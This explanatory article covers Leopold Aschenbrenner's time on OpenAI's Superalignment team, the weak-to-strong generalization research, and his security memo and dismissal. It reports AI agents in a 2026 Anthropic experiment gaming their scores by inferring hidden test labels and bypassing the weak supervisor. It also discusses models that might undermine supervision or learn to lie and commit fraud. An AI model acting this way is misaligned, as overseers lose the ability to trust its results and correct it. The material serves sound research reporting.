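# Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI: the Superalignment team and his 2024 dismissal

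## The Superalignment team and Aschenbrenner's place in it, 2023 to 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born AI researcher and investor, worked at OpenAI from 2023 until April 2024. He was on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him and told its employees that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a planning document from a day's brainstorming on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also says OpenAI would have warned him rather than fired him if it had not already warned him over a memo about its weak defences against theft by foreign actors. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" (Goldman 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). Two months after the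 firing, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the coming of superhuman AI, and launched a hedge fund of the same name.

### Why human feedback was not expected to be enough

OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The main method for aligning chatbots has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same request, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings, so people need to judge only a sample of the answers.

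All of this assumes that the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner gave the example of a superintelligent model writing about a million lines of complex code that nobody could understand. A rater could still score the code, but only on how good it looked, so training would reward code with flaws the rater had missed as much as sound code. More raters would not help much if none of them could follow the code.

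### The July 2023 announcement

OpenAI made the same argument when it announced the team on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and so "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". A footnote added that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The company said it was focusing on superintelligence rather than AGI because it did not know how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

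Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, which included persuading other machine learning and safety researchers that the challenges had been solved. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale, so that AI would do most of the work of aligning stronger AI.

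That first automated researcher would also need aligning. For tasks that people find hard to judge, the team planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and to study how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. The team's first paper, in December 2023, addressed how models generalise in this way. The team would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its tests caught them.

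OpenAI also promised the effort a share of its computing power, or "compute", and worded the promise in two ways. In the opening lines of the announcement, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20%, spread "over the next four years", to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, but said it expected many teams to contribute. The opening suggests that the compute was for the new team. The later passage would allow OpenAI to spend it elsewhere in the company, and gives no schedule.

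Either way, the promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it might buy later, so the amount would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI grew. Still, Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He added that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one.

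### Aschenbrenner's route to the team

Aschenbrenner had a background in economics. He entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. While a student, according to Goldman, he interned at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell. After graduating, he did more economics research at Oxford and elsewhere, then joined the FTX Future Fund in early 2022.

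The Future Fund was a foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its staff of about four hoped to give billions of dollars to causes including AI and biosecurity. In November 2022, Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light and FTX collapsed, causing the fund to collapse too. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had worked 70-hour weeks for almost a year to build the fund. Goldman notes that there is no evidence anyone at the fund knew the money was stolen.

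After OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had joined because alignment was "an important and solvable problem" and the company seemed ready to make a serious attempt at it. Sutskever was backing the effort, and Aschenbrenner liked the people. "Our task was to find the successor to RLHF," he said. He compared what he wanted to Operation Warp Speed, the American government's crash programme for Covid vaccines. He also said he now thought the problem was even more solvable than before.

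Aschenbrenner was on the team by 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced it and listed him as a contributor to the announcement. The only other people it named were Sutskever and Leike. A remark he made to Patel suggests he started somewhat earlier. He said that when OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he was "right before my cliff", meaning the date on which an employee's first shares vest. That date normally falls a year after the first day of work, so if OpenAI followed the usual practice, he began in about April or May 2023.

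Press reports call Aschenbrenner either a researcher or a technical program manager, someone who organises technical projects and sees that they get finished. Goldman calls him a researcher, and Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel his title. His known work fits both descriptions. He took part in research as a co-author of the team's first paper, but in the best account of him at work, a colleague describes him getting a stalled project moving.

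That colleague is Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years on leave at OpenAI and belonged to the same team. Aaronson had worked out a way to watermark ChatGPT's output so that others could more easily tell that the program had written a text, without any visible effect on the user. The idea "was just sort of languishing", he told Goldman, until Aschenbrenner arrived and said, "I'm going to take responsibility for pushing it". Watermarking had still not been released when Aschenbrenner was fired. A month later, in May 2024, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* of spending his last months at the company on "shepherding watermarking toward deployment", and of a long delay. Aaronson is a friendly witness, and in *Situational Awareness*, a blog post about Aschenbrenner's essay, he calls him a friend whom he got to know and respect on the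 team.

Other colleagues liked his manner less. An OpenAI researcher, speaking anonymously, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner spoke sharply in meetings and was alarmingly ready to "piss off the higher-ups". A former employee, also quoted anonymously by Goldman, remembered him as "a bit abrasive". Their accounts are close to Aaronson's description of someone who saw that something wasn't being done and started pressing for it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had "ruffled some feathers". He also said that OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it fired him, with warm support from Sutskever, but he is the only source for the promotion.

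### The computing promise and the end of the team

The team lasted less than a year after its announcement. On 21 May 2024, days after it broke up, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that it had relied on a far smaller allocation from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

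One of these people said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024, since the four years do not end until July 2027. But this defence is weak, because once OpenAI had dissolved the team, it could keep the promise only by counting compute that other groups used.

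OpenAI has since taken roughly that position. In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked about its safety policies. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered in a letter that OpenAI would continue to uphold the 20% promise for safety-related research over several years, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. The announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI did say in it that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI tied the compute specifically to superintelligence alignment and described the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate work already under way, so "safety-related research" is much broader than what it promised in 2023.

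Aschenbrenner told Patel that people could reasonably disagree about how much compute the team should have had. His main objection was that OpenAI had made a public commitment, used it to recruit people, and then decided not to keep it. In his view, the fixed share was meant to protect long-term research from products that would always seem more urgent, but those products took priority anyway. As a member of the team, he had reason to know, but he had also just lost his job there. Because Kahn's sources are anonymous, it is impossible to say whether Aschenbrenner's account is independent of theirs.

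Several things seem to have weakened the team at once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever never came back to work, according to Kahn, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew worse from then on. Another said it had existed from the start, which would mean the board crisis worsened the shortage but didn't cause it.

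OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in the middle of May 2024. Leike followed within days, and Editor & Publisher reported that his last day was Thursday 16 May. Aaronson wrote that Leike's exit, unlike Sutskever's, came as a shock. On 17 May Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, until they reached a "breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. The complaint about computing power therefore comes from one of the team's two leaders, on the record, as well as from Aschenbrenner and unnamed sources.

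OpenAI confirmed on the same day that the team would no longer exist as a separate unit. It told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company said the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI started breaking up the team before its leaders resigned, perhaps soon after firing Aschenbrenner. The company moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

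Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep rising with "the stakes of each new model". They described close testing of the models OpenAI was then building, with "a very tight feedback loop". Leike's team, however, had existed to prepare for systems that nobody had built yet, and Altman and Brockman said little about that work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on AGI safety were left.

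OpenAI has kept reorganising this work. By February 2026 it had disbanded a separate seven-person "mission alignment" team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July it put its safety teams under a single vice-president of research and safety, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. OpenAI still does alignment research, and its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* is for people to study how to make models follow users' intentions and report their own limitations honestly.

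## Weak-to-strong generalization, the team's first paper, December 2023

The Superalignment team published its first paper on 14 December 2023, five months after OpenAI announced the team. No broadly superhuman model existed on which to test methods of supervision, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used an analogy in which a small language model stood in for the human supervisors and a much larger one for the superhuman model. The small model labelled a set of questions, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They wanted to know whether the large model would copy the mistakes or do better than its supervisor.

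There were reasons to expect either. Training pushes the large model to match the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. But the large model has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text during pretraining, and it may have picked up the task there. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably also learned something about whether code does what a user asked for. In that case, the small model's labels only have to show the large model which task to do. Burns and colleagues used the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where the large model outperformed the small one that supervised it.

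### The experiment, step by step

Each test used questions whose true answers the researchers knew. They first fine-tuned the small model, training it further on some of the questions paired with correct answers. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled a fresh set of questions. The researchers fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those labels without showing it the true ones. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the true labels. That copy's score, the "strong ceiling", is an estimate of the best the large model could do.

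They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on the true labels. The measure is relative, so a student with a respectable PGR may still make many mistakes, as in this example, where it gets a quarter of the questions wrong.

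All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had the same general architecture and pretraining data. The largest, GPT-4 itself, used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the best-known results was a small model from this family rather than GPT-2.

### Results with plain fine-tuning

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. The most encouraging results came from 22 standard language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers had converted into yes-or-no questions. PGR was above 20% even with the weakest supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students.

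In the chess task, the models had to find the best next move in puzzles from Lichess. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell with larger students. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning.

The last task was the closest to real alignment work. The researchers used OpenAI's ChatGPT data to train reward models, which predict people's ratings in RLHF. The PGR was only about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They left out RLHF's final step, in which a chatbot is trained to score well with the reward model. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers may still have flaws that a chatbot would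 learn to exploit.

Training for longer did not reliably help. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first, then got worse within the first pass through the data as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### Three ways to improve the result

On the language tasks, the researchers got their best results by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Their auxiliary confidence loss has two parts:

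loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the supervisor gives a 30% chance of "yes" and the student gives 80%, plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30%. The confidence loss rounds the student's own answer up to 100% and mixes it with the supervisor's. With α at 0.75, the highest value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%. This is slightly above the student's original 80%, so the student can keep its answer. The researchers started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the student at first learned only from the supervisor's answers.

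With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4, Burns and colleagues put the PGR without the method at about half. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its announcement of the paper, OpenAI placed the resulting model "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also needs a task with few possible answers, because the rounding rule assumes that the researchers know roughly how many answers should be "yes". OpenAI acknowledged that the method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

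Bootstrapping helped most with chess. The researchers had the smallest model supervise a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, through two intermediate sizes, instead of having the smallest supervise the largest directly. This kept each student close in size to its supervisor, the condition under which chess students did well, and the largest students gained most. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with reward models.

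For reward models, the researchers tried generative fine-tuning. Before showing the student any preference labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the answers people had disliked, to make the relevant ideas more prominent in the model. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The PGR reached 30% to 40% only when they also stopped training when the student did best on the true labels. They called this "cheating", since nobody supervising a superhuman model would have true labels to check against. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have given the student extra help.

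### Where the analogy may break

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they train on human writing. A superhuman model might therefore learn to give the answer its human rater would give, mistakes included. The students' pretraining had not prepared them to predict small models in the same way. Fine-tuning trained them to match their supervisors' labels, but larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

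To see how much this mattered, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave away the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because if a superhuman model could predict its raters that easily, the 2023 methods would recover almost none of the performance gap.

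Their other concern was that today's pretraining data already contains human skill. GPT-4's data probably included science questions much like those in the tests, whereas no existing text shows superhuman work that a future model could learn from. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise newer vision models whose pretraining included no classification labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, and the better student scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The effect can therefore appear without leaked labels, but people recognise everyday objects well, so the test did not involve superhuman knowledge.

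The wider plan also relied on assumptions that the experiment did not test. One was that a pretrained model would be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would not already be deceiving its trainers. Another was that moderately superhuman models could solve the rest of the problem. The researchers wrote that they did not think such assumptions were necessarily valid.

### What later research found

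EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiment in 2024 with models that anyone can download, and found the same basic effect. Llama 3 8B, supervised by a Qwen model about a sixteenth of its size, beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI had seen large benefits from it only with much bigger students, so this was a weak test of OpenAI's 80% figure. Most of the other changes EleutherAI tried did not help.

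Theorists have since proposed several explanations for how a student can beat the teacher it is copying. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes this to complementary knowledge. If a teacher scores 70% and a student would score 60% on its own, but they get different questions right, the student could reach 75% after learning from the teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, linked the student's gain to how far it disagrees with its teacher. They also found that more confident predictions can help, which is consistent with the success of the confidence loss. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied simple image networks. Given plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose the benefit if training goes on too long. OpenAI had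 seen the same pattern in its language models.

Pretraining seems to matter a great deal for weak-to-strong generalization. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of versions of two families of language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors, but the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly later on. This supports the original idea that the student draws on what it has already learned. It also strengthens the concern about pretraining data, because the effect may depend on skills that human text happens to teach.

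In some mathematical models, however, weak-to-strong generalization does not require pretraining. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found conditions in simple two-layer networks under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would then produce a student with an error of 0.01. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with no more capacity than its teacher, and attributes the student's possible advantage to having too few labelled examples to copy the teacher exactly.

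Other results are less favourable. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, meaning one that settles on the right answer as data accumulates. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives bounds on the student's error that depend on the quality of the weak model, so a stronger student cannot make up for every poor supervisor. According to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), discarding doubtful labels can leave the student with poorer questions to learn from. A method that improved both labels and questions reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models in mathematics.

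Reward models remain a difficult case. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) presents evidence that students trained on weak preference labels can do well on familiar kinds of data but fail on other preference datasets. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the weak model a different job. It criticises the strong model's answer and suggests a direction for revising it, without having to know the right answer.

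### AI agents take up the problem

The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher and hoped that weak-to-strong methods would help align it. In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that AI agents were making progress on these methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one.

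The agents worked with two small open models and a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of task on which OpenAI's results had been worst. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five more days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

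The agents also found ways to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test data, so the 97% may overstate how well the method works.

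Tests on new material were more informative. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best reached 75% on mathematics and worsened performance on coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic described the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues wrote that it had scored 78% in the original tests, well below the best. They suspected that the gain was small because of how they had drawn out the model's own judgments. The agents have so far shown that they can raise the PGR quickly on small models, but not that the improvement carries over to the models people use.

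### Aschenbrenner's part in the paper and the grants

Aschenbrenner is sixth of the paper's twelve authors. A footnote marks all of them except Leike and Sutskever as "Primary authors". Another primary author, Pavel Izmailov, lost his job at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner. Burns and colleagues described the work as a joint project and did not say who did what, so readers cannot tell which experiments or passages were Aschenbrenner's.

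OpenAI's announcement lists Aschenbrenner third of eight authors, after Collin Burns and Leike, and names three of the other primary authors only as contributors. This is slight evidence that he had a larger part in presenting the work than some of his colleagues. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) published the paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, three months after his dismissal, with his name still on it.

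His role is better documented in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme that OpenAI launched with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on the same day as the paper. It offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The programme covered weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the use of AI to help people evaluate AI. It also absorbed more than $2 million in planned prizes that Burns had mentioned in a preview talk on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

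OpenAI listed Aschenbrenner first among the contributors, who were not in alphabetical order. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his blog For Our Posterity, he wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt. Both details are consistent with a leading role in organising the grants programme, though neither page describes his duties.

### His views after leaving OpenAI

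Aschenbrenner continued to favour this line of research. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that he was "particularly partial to this direction (and perhaps biased)" because he had helped introduce it. He described the result as crossing "some (but certainly not all)" of the gap between supervisor and student. He hoped that generalization would help where people could not follow a model's reasoning even with AI assistance. He argued that a superhuman model that was breaking the law would probably already have a concept of lawbreaking, and that the task was to draw on that concept with weak supervision.

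Aschenbrenner did not expect one method to be enough, so his "default plan" was to "muddle through" with several, including AI assistants for human raters, lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, and tests on deliberately misaligned models. As in the team's 2023 plan, the first systems aligned this way would then do most of the remaining research. He called himself a strong optimist about solving the technical problem and said he had argued against a pause in AI development. But he conceded in a footnote that muddling through was "in some sense a terrible plan" given the stakes.

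He told Patel that a pretrained model was not scheming against anyone, which was also an assumption of the 2023 paper. He expected trouble from later training on long tasks. A model rewarded for making money might learn to lie or commit fraud because those strategies worked, and human ratings might not be enough to stop it. He thought people might be able to read the reasoning of the first such systems in plain English, but he doubted that this would last, since reasoning in words is probably inefficient.

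He was most frightened by how fast AI might improve. If AI systems took over AI research, he thought, they might go from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Methods that had worked would fail with little warning, when failures could be catastrophic. Automated alignment researchers would help, but people would have to decide whether to trust their findings, and alignment had fewer clear measures of success than other AI research. Anthropic's later experiment supports some of this. The agents improved quickly on a problem that the researchers had chosen because it had a clear score, but they also gamed the score.

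Aschenbrenner also thought that alignment depended on who was ahead. He told Patel that commercial labs racing each other could not stop for three months to get alignment right, or give it 90% of their compute, without falling behind. A clear lead would give them that time, but they would lose it if China stole their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

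## The security memo and the warning from HR, 2023

In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from his June 2024 interview with Patel. He thought the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" against foreign actors who might steal its model weights or its "key algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods that help a company train better models with the same chips. A thief could run the model at once with the weights. Using the methods would still require paying for training, but the thief could apply them to later models too.

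Aschenbrenner showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI had a major security incident, which prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he told Patel. The human resources department (HR) then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board.

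He also said that the HR representative had called worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive. He is the only source for this remark. OpenAI did not respond to the newsletter Transformer's request for comment on the interview, according to its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A spokesperson later acknowledged that he had raised concerns, but her published statement did not address the warning or what HR had told him.

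American technology companies had good reason to worry about Chinese espionage. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks. But HR would have had grounds to object if Aschenbrenner's memo recommended more suspicion of Chinese colleagues rather than just better security, since federal and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people from jobs because of their nationality. The memo is not public, so outsiders cannot check how he worded it. He conceded that he "probably wasn't at my most diplomatic".

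### Why he went to the board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. It still did in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) described the company as "completely controlled by its nonprofit board". The directors were responsible for OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, rather than for shareholders' profits. Poor security threatened that mission, because if a foreign government stole the weights of a powerful model, OpenAI could no longer decide who used it or with what safeguards. The directors could also dismiss the chief executive, and they would have struggled to judge his record on security if they heard about it only from him.

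By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. Sutskever also co-led Aschenbrenner's team. Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel which directors received the memo, so it is unclear how far outside his normal reporting line he went.

Patel raised the obvious defence of OpenAI, that Aschenbrenner had gone "outside the regular chain of command". This matters to a company because managers may already be fixing a problem, or may know why it is less serious than it looks, and directors who hear from one worried employee may not learn this. But Patel thought it odd for HR to expect an adversarial relationship with a board whose job was to keep OpenAI to its mission.

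Some of the leadership had seen the memo weeks earlier, so Aschenbrenner had also tried the chain of command first. He did not say whether they had begun to act on it. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi wrote that readers could call Aschenbrenner's conduct either going outside the chain of command or whistleblowing. Zvi clearly favoured the second, but reminded readers that they had heard only one side. If Aschenbrenner described the warning accurately, OpenAI disciplined him for telling its own directors about a risk they were supposed to oversee.

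### Which security incident?

A month after the interview, in July 2024, The New York Times reported a breach that OpenAI had never made public, in a story the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two unnamed people told the Times that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models, so the theft involved the kind of technical knowledge that Aschenbrenner's memo was about, but not model weights.

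OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They took the hacker for a private individual and knew of no links to a foreign state, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security and did not report it to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

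The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach" and alluded to the breach on a podcast. Other outlets tied the memo more closely to the breach. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that the breach "led" him to send it. OpenAI seems to have accepted that he had meant this incident. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and shared his commitment to safe AGI, but disagreed with many of his later claims. These included his "characterizations of our security, notably this incident", which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". A shorter version of the story, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, omits that last point and the fact that executives had informed the board, so its readers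 had no reason to notice a problem with the dates.

Aschenbrenner said he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident, but he probably joined OpenAI in about April or May 2023, after the hacker broke in. Even if he meant the April meeting where OpenAI told its staff, he would have had to join by about March to write the memo several weeks earlier, and his unvested shares suggest he joined later than that.

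He was therefore probably talking about a different incident, no earlier than about May 2023. A footnote to Patel's transcript supports this, stating that an item once linked at that point "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", but it does not identify the item. If the link was there when Patel published the interview, it cannot have led to the Times story, which appeared a month later, but he could have added it afterwards.

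If two separate incidents have been treated as one, OpenAI could be right that it dealt with the first before Aschenbrenner arrived, and he could be right that a later one prompted him to go to the board. He may also have misremembered the order, or the Times may have had unpublished reasons for linking him to the earlier breach. Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel what happened in the incident he reported or when, and Bourgeois's statement dealt only with the breach in the Times story. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the incident he reported was, or whether the directors would have heard about it without him.

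### OpenAI's defence of its security

Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, defended the company's record to the Times. "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT," he said. He said the company was working to understand the risks, stay ahead of them and become more resilient. He accepted that hiring talented people from around the world "comes with some risks", but said that OpenAI needed "the best and brightest minds". OpenAI had also set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency.

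Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI's leaders used to assure him that security was their top priority. But when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs, he said, security never came first. He and Knight could both be right, because a company can spend money on security for years and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner was worried about future models, whereas Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not do society great harm.

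OpenAI published more about its protections around the time of the interview. In May 2024 it proposed six measures to make AI infrastructure more secure and protect model weights, as The Decoder reported. In June it described the security of its research supercomputers. More than one person had to approve access to unreleased model weights, and OpenAI restricted what data could leave the systems that held them, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. These "high-level details", as OpenAI called them, describe its security in mid-2024, so they do not settle whether Aschenbrenner was right about 2023.

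OpenAI tightened security considerably in 2025. In July the Financial Times reported stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough staff vetting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under a practice called "information tenting", employees could discuss a secret project only with colleagues who had clearance for it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had used this practice while developing its o1 model. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection, and required fingerprint scans for some parts of its offices. Some employees found the restrictions almost unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI later adjusted the rules but continued to divide information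 between separate groups.

These changes resemble what Aschenbrenner had wanted, but there is little sign that his memo caused them. OpenAI sped them up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers protect against the theft of weights and research secrets, but they would not prevent this kind of copying, called distillation, because it requires only a model's answers. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach, and a spokesperson said it was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

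### The board crisis and the employee letter

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Toner later accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she published a research paper. By then, she said, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire him (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Aschenbrenner did not claim to Patel that his memo had influenced the decision to fire Altman.

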